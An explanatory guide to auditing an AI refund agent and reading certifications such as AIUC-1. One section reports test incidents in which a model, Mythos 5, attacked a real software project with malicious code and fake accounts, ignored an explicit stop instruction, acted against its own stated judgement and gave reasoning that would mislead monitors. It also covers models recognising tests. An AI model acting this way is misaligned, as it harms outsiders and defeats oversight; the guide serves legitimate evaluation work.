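The auditor can combine the two approaches by starting each test with a real customer's opening message and letting a model continue the conversation. The auditor should also compare the test results with real conversations. If people find 10 failures in 500 real conversations but only 2 in 500 simulated ones, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The simulated customers are then probably too easy for the agent to handle, and the auditor shouldn't use them to estimate the failure rate.

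Copies of tools can also be too easy. A copy of the payment system may always respond instantly, while the live one sometimes takes so long that the agent tries again and pays twice. Invented orders may leave out split deliveries and part payment by gift card. The auditor should base the copy's errors and delays on the live system's logs, then have the retailer run a few harmless operations, such as looking up an order, on both systems to confirm that the results match.

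### Models that recognise a test

An agent can also behave differently if an unrealistic test lets it recognise that it is being tested. The most detailed recent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it tasked Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, with retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model instead attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code.

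In October, the institute published a replay of the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps, while a simulator without internet access generated the tools' responses.

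Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Yet with only about four edits, it usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they had given that answer, though for some the gap between answer and action depended on how the question was worded. Anthropic ran its own replay from one point in the incident, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of those runs, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

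An auditor learns little from asking a refund agent whether it would break the returns policy. Kang and colleagues found the same with simulated company decisions.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks and recorded how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
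|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Claude Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when it hit an obstacle. The refund agent could get a perfect score for the same reason if the test copy of the refund tool rejected every improper payment.

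Two kinds of suspicion make these results harder to interpret. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may act worse than it would in reality, because nobody would get hurt. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated in 89 percent of runs, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 percent for the others. A model that thinks someone is testing its conduct may act better than usual. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often and attacked much less. The researchers can't tell whether those models are safer or better at recognising the test.

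All of this happened in cybersecurity exercises with some safeguards switched off, and the researchers do not extend their findings to other settings. An ordinary misreading of the returns policy probably doesn't depend on whether the conversation looks like a test. But a customer named "Test User 7" with order number 12345 might lead the model to check the policy more carefully than it would for a real customer.

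It is difficult to remove every clue that a conversation is a test. UK AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was, despite precautions. The auditor can instead measure how well the model distinguishes tests from real conversations. After a sample of test conversations, it can ask the model what each one was for, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, and then ask the same about real conversations. If the model labels 40 percent of the test conversations and 38 percent of the real ones as tests, it can barely tell them apart. If it labels only 2 percent of the real ones as tests, the auditor should make the test more realistic before trusting a clean result.

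In the replay, Mythos 5 often justified its attack with reasons that did not follow from the evidence. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers note that Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed a similar earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A judge model for the refund agent should therefore grade the tool records first, without seeing the agent's justification for the refund.

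### Keeping tests away from live systems

A realistic copy of the tools needs reliable isolation, which several tests in 2026 lacked. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Hiring a specialist firm evidently does not guarantee isolation. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* attributes the error in the first three Anthropic cases that became public to the outside testing firm Irregular, and adds that Irregular made the same mistake with OpenAI's models, which then hacked a real target.

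UK AISI's case was different because it had deliberately given the models internet access, as it normally did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs. The incidents began on 25 July, and according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered them on 28 July when it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) now calls for test environments that prevent harm however the model behaves.

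A refund agent is far less likely to attack another company, but a badly isolated test could send real money or email thousands of real customers. Before the first test, the buyer should ask the auditor to show that the test system can't reach the live payment system, the live email server or the open internet. The test copy should use passwords and keys that the live systems reject, so that a wrong address in a settings file does no damage. Someone should also watch outgoing traffic during the test and be able to stop it immediately. Telling the agent in its instructions that "this is only a simulation" doesn't prevent it from reaching live systems.

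### Singapore's pilot and its successor

Singapore has tried this kind of testing on working products. In February 2025 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, and IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May it had paired 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that participants found it hard to decide what to test. They rarely used ready-made test sets, except to check for harmful content in public-facing applications. Most wrote tests for the particular application, and many added deliberate attacks or simulations of unusual cases.

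Human review and judge models were the most popular ways to grade the results. The foundation concluded that people alone can't grade at the necessary scale, but that judge models need careful design and comparison with human grades. It also recommended checking the steps inside an application as well as its final output, and called this necessary for agents.

The pilot's findings describe practitioners' experience and do not measure how well their methods work. Only 5 of the 17 applications served external users, and 12 kept a person involved, so the pilot provides less evidence about an agent that sends customers money by itself.

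A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025. Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents prompt injections* (2025) reports that the sandbox expanded testing to include agents, data leakage and prompt injection. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. The latest 13 case studies include a multilingual customer-support chatbot and a retail chatbot that answers only from approved company FAQs, both fairly similar to the retailer's agent.

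The case studies can help a buyer plan a test, but they won't show which product is safer. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, the results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester. Participants publish limited details, which should include the thresholds that separated good results from bad and how they set those thresholds. The sandbox issues no certificate, so a vendor's participation shows only that a test took place.

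In May 2026, Singapore announced an accreditation programme for firms that test AI systems. The programme covers technical competence and readiness to test against a defined scope, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmark tests and simulated attacks on generative AI. The standard is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

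## Reading a certificate: AIUC-1 from application to renewal

A vendor can apply for an AIUC-1 certificate for its agent, whereas Singapore's sandbox issues no certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the audit firms, tests the agents and issues the certificates. Audit firms such as Schellman and Sensiba assess the applicant's controls, which are the safeguards and routines meant to keep the agent within bounds.

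This differs from SOC 2, where the accounting firm that examines a company also issues the report. When it joined the scheme in February, Schellman (2026) announced that it would collect evidence and write reports, while AIUC would run the technical tests and issue the certificates. Schellman's name beside an AIUC-1 certificate therefore does not show that Schellman decided to grant it.

### The steps to a certificate

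Suppose the company that rents the retailer its agent platform applies for AIUC-1. The vendor first chooses which agent to certify, a step called scoping. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) explains that companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest. But they don't have to, and Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". A vendor could certify an agent that answers questions about deliveries and leave out the version that pays refunds. AIUC could easily add a definition, since it proposed one to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026.

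The scope also determines which requirements apply. The refund agent doesn't write software, so the requirement about secure code probably wouldn't apply to it. Two certified agents may therefore have met different requirements.

Next, AIUC's staff gather the vendor's policies, technical documents and test procedures and look for gaps. They help the vendor close those gaps, which can include changing the agent's technical safeguards. AIUC then tests the repaired agent, so it acts as both consultant and assessor, while Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor. A buyer relying on the certificate should ask which safeguards AIUC helped to design and how many gaps it found at the start.

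AIUC's technical tests come after the repairs. They include attacks and attempts to extract data or make the agent misuse its tools. Schellman writes that these tests evaluate the system "in production", so a vendor whose agent can pay out money should ask how AIUC prevents the tests from triggering real payments.

The audit firm then reviews the evidence, which according to Sensiba (2026) includes the live system's code, configuration and logs. This is much better access than chat alone, and it would let an auditor check what enforces the $100 refund limit. AIUC reviews the firm's report before deciding on the certificate.

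Schellman says the whole process takes four to eight weeks. Fin, which makes a certified customer-service agent, gives a range of four to ten weeks in *AIUC-1 Certification*. Prices don't appear to be public.

### Quarterly retests and annual renewal

A certificate is valid for 12 months, and Fin explains that the agent must undergo technical tests at least every three months to keep it. The full audit happens only once a year, so Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest as well as the certificate.

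The retests are an advantage over a one-off audit, but they leave long gaps. If the refund agent started to fail the day after a retest, it could handle 300,000 conversations before the next one.

The vendor is supposed to control changes during those gaps. The standard requires it to define which changes need formal approval, including a new model or a material change to the instructions. AIUC also gives a 10 percent change in evaluation results as an example. That threshold would be far too loose for the refund agent. If its success rate fell from 99 to 90 percent, its failures would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a month without reaching the threshold.

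AIUC revises the standard every quarter and publishes the changes, so a buyer should also check which release an agent met. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends that an assurance record identify the tested configuration, the version of the criteria, the dates and scope of testing, any open findings and the current status. A buyer relying on an AIUC-1 certificate can ask its holder for that record.

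Buyers can also look for certified vendors in the STAR registry, a public list of companies' security assessments. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), which runs the registry, added AIUC-1 to it on 30 June. The alliance helped to develop AIUC-1, so a listing makes a certificate easier to find but is not independent confirmation of it.

### Who accredits the auditors

In Schellman's announcement, the firm's chief executive mentions AIUC-1 and accreditation by ANAB, the US national accreditation board, in the same sentence. The accreditation she refers to is for certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but a reader could easily conclude that ANAB accredits AIUC-1 auditors.

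AIUC itself accredits the AIUC-1 auditors, and Sensiba calls it "the accrediting body". Sensiba received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026. It then carried out a "witness audit", in which AIUC watched it assess Cresta, an AI platform for customer service, and announced full accreditation on 4 November. Watching a real audit is a more demanding check than reading an application, but AIUC also benefits when more firms sell its certificate.

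The same confusion could arise with other firms. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* markets AIUC-1 to BSI's customers, but BSI's UKAS accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001.

### What AIUC tests and what documents can satisfy

The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its submission, has 51 active requirements. Six of them call for outside testing of how the agent behaves, at least every three months:

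| Requirement | Subject of the test | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| B001 | Resistance to attacks | A message poses as a manager's order to pay |
| C010 | Harmful output, such as bias, anger or deception | A rude customer provokes an insult |
| C011 | Subjects outside the agent's purpose | A customer asks for medical advice |
| C012 | Other serious risks that the company has listed | A customer asks for a refund after the deadline |
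| D002 | Invented facts | A customer asks about a warranty that doesn't exist |
| D004 | Misuse of tools | A customer asks for a refund above the limit |

Six out of 51 requirements is a small share, but it may understate the effort, since one round of attacks may take far more work than writing ten policies.

Many of the other requirements concern technical safeguards, such as keeping each customer's data separate or restricting the agent to approved tools. An auditor can check the code and settings to see that a safeguard exists and how it works, but this doesn't show how often it fails.

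A company can meet much of the rest of the standard with documents. It needs written plans for handling a security breach, harmful output and costly invented facts. It must also keep a record of where it processes data and show that it has vetted its model supplier. For F001 and F002, the requirements on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, the main evidence is test results from the developer of the underlying model. AIUC could therefore certify an agent without testing it for either kind of misuse. Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society categories, because they include requirements that involve judgement and that a company can meet with documents alone.

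AIUC's submission also identifies five requirements as optional:

- C007: flagging high-risk output for human review.
- C008: monitoring the agent's output across the categories of risk.
- C009: letting users stop or redirect the agent and report problems.
- E013: running a quality management system.
- E017: documenting how the system works.

C008 matters most to a buyer worried about drift. A certified vendor must keep logs and watch for attacks, but it may have chosen not to monitor the agent's ordinary answers between quarterly tests. A buyer relying on the certificate should ask whether the vendor selected C008 and, if so, how many conversations it samples.

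E017 matters to a retailer that rents its agent because it includes an explanation of which safeguards the platform handles and which the deployer must set up. Without that explanation, each company may assume the other has set the refund limit.

### An unauthorised refund, step by step

AIUC's submission works through a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. AIUC wrote the example for financial institutions, but it fits the retailer almost exactly:

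1. The company defines what the control must achieve. The refund agent may use only the order lookup and the refund tool, and may pay no more than $100, to the original card.
2. The auditor checks how the company enforces this. The evidence is the configuration that restricts the agent to those tools (D003.1), the payment limit (D003.2) and the records of tool calls (D003.3). Human approval of sensitive actions (D003.4) is a supplement that the company can choose.
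3. A tester tries to break the limits (D004.1). The tester might ask for $140, request payment to a different card or try to open another customer's order.
4. The report records the pass mark, the failures, any repairs and retests, the remaining risk, the conditions of approval and the level at which monitoring should raise an alarm.
5. The company that uses the agent decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. AIUC says explicitly that this decision doesn't belong to the assessor or the maker of the tool.

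In this example, the two halves of AIUC-1 support each other. A tester who fails to get $140 out of the agent might just have been unpersuasive, but if the auditor has also seen that the payment system rejects anything above $100, the failed attempt is much stronger evidence that the limit holds.

However, it covers only refunds that exceed the agent's authority. Suppose a customer asks for $60 back on a kettle bought 40 days ago, but the returns window is 30 days. The agent could grant the refund using the right tool, staying under the limit and paying the original card, so none of the controls in step 2 would stop it. The tool test might not include this case either, because it mainly checks whether the agent exceeds its permissions.

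The company's list of serious risks determines what the tester tries under C012, so this failure is tested only if the list includes "refunds that break the returns policy." A platform vendor is unlikely to add that risk for one retailer, since each of its customers has a different policy. The retailer can ask to see the vendor's list, and if the risk isn't on it, the retailer will have to pay for its own test.

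### Companies that hold the certificate

*AIUC-1*, an unsigned wiki on ai-era.pages.dev, lists several certified companies. UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, obtained AIUC-1 certification in March 2026 after tests covering more than 2,000 risk scenarios. Intercom is certified for its customer-service agent Fin, ElevenLabs for AI voices, and KPMG for one of its own agents.

UiPath's number doesn't show how safe its agent is, because it comes without the number of failures. It is also hard to compare with Sensiba's statement that every agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before certification, since one scenario may use several prompts.

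Intercom's certificate is the most relevant to the retailer, because Fin does the same kind of work as the refund agent. But a business that uses Fin supplies its own help pages and rules and may connect its own tools, so the retailer should ask Intercom which tools were switched on during the tests and whether any could move money.

Some certified companies describe the result more confidently than AIUC does. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in demanding work. In its submission, AIUC wrote that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. A buyer relying on the certificate should go by AIUC's more modest description.

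Several holders also have other ties to the scheme, so their praise for AIUC-1 isn't independent evidence that it works. ElevenLabs contributed technical work to the standard, and Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits. KPMG is joining the consortium of security leaders that helps shape the standard, and AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said KPMG's certification opens the door to "a broader assurance relationship". None of this is improper, and companies often help write the standards they later follow.

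### The AICPA's joint offering

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the much larger AICPA, which writes the SOC 2 criteria. The partners describe their new certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

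Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense for a buyer because SOC 2 covers the vendor's general security, such as who can open the customer database, while AIUC-1 covers what the agent does with its access. The combination could also bring more outside scrutiny to the auditors, because peer review covers accounting firms' SOC 2 work. A buyer should ask whether the reviewers would also look at the AIUC-1 work. The concern about AIUC's many roles remains, and the partnership gives the AICPA an interest in the certificate's success.

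The joint certification is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy. The SOC 2 half is also changing. The AICPA is taking comments on revised criteria until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). A vendor that advertises the joint certification in December 2026 is either part of the pilot or presenting two separate documents as one.

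### The conflict of interest

Zeltser's main concern is that AIUC earns money at several stages of the same process. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible for AI agents. He cites Zack Korman, a critic of the scheme, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Like Scholl, Zeltser compares the arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies before 2008.

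The vendor also chooses its auditor, as in most audits. But AIUC-1's auditors have an additional reason to be agreeable. They need AIUC's accreditation to stay in the business, and AIUC could withdraw it from a firm that repeatedly criticised its tests. There is no public evidence that AIUC has used this power to influence an audit.

AIUC warns in its submission that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can become a source of "correlated false confidence". This applies to AIUC-1 itself, because AIUC tests every agent. A type of attack missing from its library would go untested for every certificate, whichever firm did the audit.

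AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear the losses if it certified and then insured a dangerous agent. This is a better answer than an appeal to reputation because it doesn't depend on a scandal becoming public.

The strength of this answer depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose, ignoring the insurance premium, that AIUC would earn $40,000 from certifying a doubtful agent that has a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 million insured loss. If AIUC bears the whole loss, its expected cost is $50,000, so it does better to refuse. If it bears a tenth of the loss, its expected cost is $5,000, so it does better to certify.

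AIUC might bear only a small part of the insured losses if, for example, a separate insurer carried the policies and paid AIUC a commission. That insurer would have its own reason to check AIUC's tests, but AIUC would lose much less from a lenient certificate.

### Evidence that would test AIUC's reply

As of early December 2026, AIUC doesn't appear to have published policy wording or claims data. Several kinds of evidence would help a buyer judge the founders' argument.

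AIUC could disclose what share of a claim it would pay itself and what share, if any, another insurer would pay. The number of certified companies that buy the insurance matters just as much. If only one in ten buys it, AIUC would have no insurance losses from the other nine.

The policy's terms would show which failures AIUC has a reason to prevent. The retailer's worst realistic problem may be 1,000 wrongful refunds of $100 in a month. With a deductible of $10,000 per incident, the insurer would pay nothing unless the policy treats all 1,000 as one incident. An exclusion for changes made since the last quarterly test could also remove much of the cover, because changes cause many failures. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the customers lose money but the retailer may have no claim to make, so even an insurer that bore every insured loss would have little reason to look for that failure.

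Premiums could provide evidence sooner than claims. If AIUC's tests predict losses, the insurer should charge less for agents that do well on them. If it charges the same rate for every certified agent, it may not find the test results very informative.

Claims data would be the most direct evidence, but it will take years to accumulate. Even if 50 insured agents went a year without a claim, the true claim rate could still be as high as 6 percent a year. Comparing certified agents with similar uncertified ones would be more informative than a low claim rate alone, because careful companies may be more likely to apply.

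Finally, AIUC could publish how many applicants it has refused and how many certificates it has suspended after a quarterly retest. This would take little work and wouldn't require naming anyone. If both numbers were zero, the applicants might all be excellent, but buyers would have good reason to doubt the certification.

A relying buyer should also ask whom the insurance protects. A platform vendor's policy would normally cover the vendor's own losses and liabilities. If the agent overpays the retailer's customers, the retailer would first have to show that the vendor owes it compensation, and their contract may limit that compensation to a few months' fees.

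### AIUC-1 beside SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

A vendor may show the retailer all three documents:

| | SOC 2 Type 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over a service's systems and data | How a company manages its AI | A named agent |
| Author of the criteria | AICPA | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Issuer | The accounting firm | The certification body | AIUC |
| Check on the auditor | Review by another accounting firm | National accreditation body, if the certifier is accredited | AIUC |
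| Required tests of the agent's behaviour | None | None | At least every three months |

Suppose the refund agent starts telling customers that they have 60 days to return a kettle instead of 30. A SOC 2 report might show that only authorised staff can edit the returns policy, which would make tampering a less likely cause. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would indicate that the vendor has a routine for investigating and correcting such errors. AIUC-1 is the only one of the three that requires someone to question the agent to see whether it invents facts, though the tester might not ask about this retailer's deadline.

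Schellman and Zeltser describe AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 as complementary. Schellman sells assessments for both, but the argument is sound. A quarterly test can find a failure, and a good management system makes it more likely that someone fixes the cause.

AIUC-1 is the most relevant of the three to the retailer's question about refunds, but it depends most on a single company. The retailer should give it more weight if the vendor shares the full report, including the failures and the latest quarterly results. If the vendor shares only the certificate, the retailer learns that AIUC was satisfied with some version of the agent at some point in the past year.

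## Re-checking an audit's evidence

A buyer who receives a full audit report can check some of the evidence behind it. The checks range from a 15-minute search to a second audit at full price, and the buyer can stop as soon as one gives good reason to reject the report.

### Registers and other reports

The easiest check is to look up the certificate in the issuer's register or, for AIUC-1, in the STAR registry. The retailer should compare the holder's legal name, the product and the expiry date with those on the document, then look up the certifier with its accreditation body. These checks can expose a forged or expired certificate, or one that belongs to a different product, but they don't show whether the tests behind a genuine certificate were any good. SOC 2 reports have no central register, so the retailer would have to ask the accounting firm whether it issued the report, using contact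 details found outside the report.

A retailer that rents software from many vendors may already hold several reports by the same auditor. Comparing them takes an afternoon and can expose copied test results, as it did with the Delve drafts. But an auditor who did no work can now use a language model to word each report differently, so varied wording is weak evidence that the auditor did the work. Details that the vendor can confirm, such as the order number in a failed test or the date of a repair, are harder to invent.

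### Transcripts and repeated tests

Suppose an auditor reports one wrongly granted refund in 1,260 test conversations, and the pass mark allows two. The retailer draws 300 of the passed transcripts at random and has its own staff grade them without seeing the auditor's verdicts. At three minutes each, this takes 15 hours. If the staff find no missed failures, the retailer can be 95 percent confident that the auditor missed no more than 10. Two missed failures would be enough to change the result from a pass to a fail, and to rule that out with the same confidence, the staff would have to read about 980 transcripts.

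To find wrongly granted refunds, the retailer can do better than a random sample by checking every conversation in which the agent granted a refund. If there are 400 of these among the 1,260, the staff can read them all in 20 hours.

Re-grading exposes grading errors, but not failures that the auditor's tests never triggered. It also won't expose a fabricated transcript unless the retailer compares the transcripts with the test payment system's own log. A relying buyer needs the vendor's permission to see this evidence. The vendor may refuse in order to protect its customers' data, but that is a weak reason if the tests used fictional customers.

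Next, the retailer can rerun some of the tests. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors should ask whether vendors must back up a claimed repair with evidence, and rerunning the failed case is the most direct evidence. The retailer should also rerun unrepaired failures on the version the auditor tested. Suppose an attack worked in two of five runs during the audit but fails in all 20 of the retailer's runs. If the attack's success rate were unchanged, a split this uneven would occur only about 3 percent of the time. The retailer may have a different version of the agent, or the auditor may have recorded the attack incorrectly.

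Rerunning cases the agent passed can reveal a more serious problem. If the agent fails in fewer than 0.4 percent of conversations, three or more failures in 100 randomly chosen reruns would happen less than 1 percent of the time. Because reruns use the auditor's cases, they can't reveal a weakness that those cases didn't cover.

A buyer can test the agent with private cases. A retailer might take 50 awkward requests from its complaints file, change the names and try them on the agent. A buyer relying on the audit can do the same if the vendor gives it a trial account with the refund tool switched on. Even if the agent passes all 50, its failure rate could still be 6 percent, so this check is better for finding a particular weakness than for measuring how often the agent fails. The vendor can read the cases in its logs afterwards, so the retailer needs new ones next time.

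### Planting known defects

All these checks cover what the auditor reported. To learn what the auditor misses, a buyer who commissions the audit can plant defects in a copy of the agent and count how many the auditor finds. Programmers use the same method to test software and call it error seeding.

The retailer might plant ten defects. In one, the returns window is 60 days for customers who write in Spanish. In another, the payment system pays twice if the first attempt times out. Others let the agent open another customer's order or pay a refund to a new card. The retailer should spread the defects over several copies of the agent, because one defect can hide another. For example, if an agent refuses every refund, testing won't show that its $100 refund limit is missing.

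Suppose the auditor finds six of the ten. The best estimate of its detection rate is 60 percent, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 26 to 88 percent, so it could be missing about three quarters of such defects or only about one in eight. Even if it found all ten, its true rate could be as low as 69 percent. With 30 found out of 50, the interval would narrow to between 45 and 74 percent, but few retailers would pay someone to build 50 realistic defects.

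The retailer may learn more from the four missed defects than from the percentage. If all four appeared only in Spanish conversations, the auditor barely tested in Spanish, and the retailer can ask it to test more in Spanish before finishing the report.

The result also gives a rough estimate of how many genuine defects remain. If the auditor found six of the ten planted defects and nine genuine ones, and the two kinds were equally hard to find, the agent had about 9 / 0.6 = 15 genuine defects, of which the auditor missed six. Using the ends of the confidence interval instead of 60 percent gives a total from 10 to 34. The assumption of equal difficulty is also doubtful, because people tend to plant mistakes they can imagine, while the worst genuine ones may be those nobody thought of.

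How to interpret a missed defect depends on how often the planted defect appears. If it affects one conversation in 200, an auditor who runs 600 random tests has a 95 percent chance of triggering it, so a miss probably reflects poor grading or poor test design. If it affects one in 2,000, the chance is only 26 percent, and a miss may be bad luck. The retailer should also include a few harmless changes, since an auditor who reports every oddity as a defect would otherwise get a perfect score.

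The contract should state that there may be planted defects, but not what or where they are. The retailer also has to remove them from any change history the auditor can read, and make sure no defective copy reaches customers.

A buyer relying on the audit can't run this check without the vendor's help, but it can ask whether the auditor has taken such a test and how the auditor did. Few auditors will have a good answer. Kim and colleagues, who proposed the framework for checking both process and outcomes, found that most approaches to evaluating AI lack evidence that they work in practice. They tried their framework on two real systems, a document-tagging tool and a tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The trials revealed problems specific to each system, but trials of this kind can't show what share of problems a method misses, because nobody knows how many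 a real system has.

### A second auditor

The most expensive check is to pay a second firm to audit the same scope, which would cost about another $30,000 for the refund agent. The second firm should use the same scope statement and definition of failure, but shouldn't see the first report until it has finished its own audit.

If the first auditor finds 12 defects, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, the second auditor found half of the first auditor's defects. It therefore perhaps found half of all the defects, which suggests a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. This estimate will be too low if both auditors look in the same places. Two that use the same library of attacks could produce almost identical lists and still miss the same defects.

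Two auditors' failure rates can differ by chance alone. If each checks 1,260 random conversations, and one finds one wrongly granted refund while the other finds four, chance could easily explain the difference. If the second finds eight, chance would produce a gap that large only about 4 percent of the time. Each auditor can then grade the other's transcripts. If they agree on the grades, the difference probably comes from the choice of tests or from changes to the agent.

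### Percentages without a method

A vendor can advertise precise results that a buyer has no way to check. Moduna, which sells tests of AI agents, says that 4 percent of customer support agents make unauthorised tool calls. It also reports an 11 percent rate of invented answers to ambiguous policy questions, and says that 31 percent of AI models show signs of recognising a test during quality checks but not in live use. Moduna describes these figures as its own audit findings and lists outside research in support, but it doesn't say how many agents it audited, how it chose them, or what it counted as a failure.

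The same page has a sample report on one customer support agent, with figures of 31 percent for recognising tests and 11 percent for invented answers. These match two of the three headline figures. This may be a coincidence, but a buyer can't tell whether the headline figures summarise hundreds of audits or one example.

The sample report is more useful than the headlines because it includes some counts. The agent made an improper refund in 3 of 12 variants of a scenario, which is compatible with a true rate from 5 to 57 percent. In 44 pairs of conversations with the same facts, it approved 41 percent of refunds for calm customers and 55 percent for angry ones. Moduna calls this a 34 percent lift, which is about six more approvals. If anger changed six refusals into approvals and never did the reverse, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 percent of the time if anger had no effect.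 If 12 decisions changed to approvals and 6 changed to refusals, the figure would be about 24 percent. The sample doesn't include that breakdown, so a customer should ask for it in a real report.

### Claims with individual grades

A security assessment published in November 2026 gives readers much more information. FIOR, a British start-up, sells a gateway that checks an AI agent's actions against a company's rules and blocks forbidden ones before they run. The security firm NCC Group assessed it under a scheme of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). According to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, assessors examined 72 claims and could grade each as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. They recorded no unmet claims, no assumptions and one doubt, which was whether people with disabilities could install, use and maintain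 the product securely.

NCC Group (2025) describes the method in terms of claims, arguments and evidence. For the refund agent, a claim might be that it can't pay more than $100 per order. The argument would be that the payment system enforces the limit whatever the model submits. The evidence would be the payment system's settings and a log of 20 rejected attempts to pay $140. A reader who doubts the claim can see which part to challenge.

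Readers of the FIOR report could also compare the company's marketing with what the assessors saw. FIOR says that no information leaves the customer's systems, but Biometric Update noticed that the report documents outgoing connections to a control system hosted by FIOR. The claim may still be true, since the report doesn't specify what data those connections carry, but a buyer can now ask FIOR about them.

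The assessment applies only to version 26.2, and later releases need a new assessment. The report is dated 9 November, three days before that version's release, so a careful buyer would ask FIOR to confirm that the released files are identical to the assessed ones. NCSC's *Cyber Resilience Testing Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) concentrates on a product's software and its use under common attacks, and refers developers who face stronger attackers to a separate hardware assessment. The scheme also examines whether a product can protect itself, not whether every advertised function works, so a retailer can't conclude from 71 favourable grades that the gateway would stop an improper refund.

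### When the reader can't see the evidence

Separate claims are less helpful if the evidence for them is secret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also sets out numbered claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Misalignment here means a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report in August and gave a fuller one to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI.

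In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the risk but trusted the monitoring too much.

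The reviewers worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, though it did neither.

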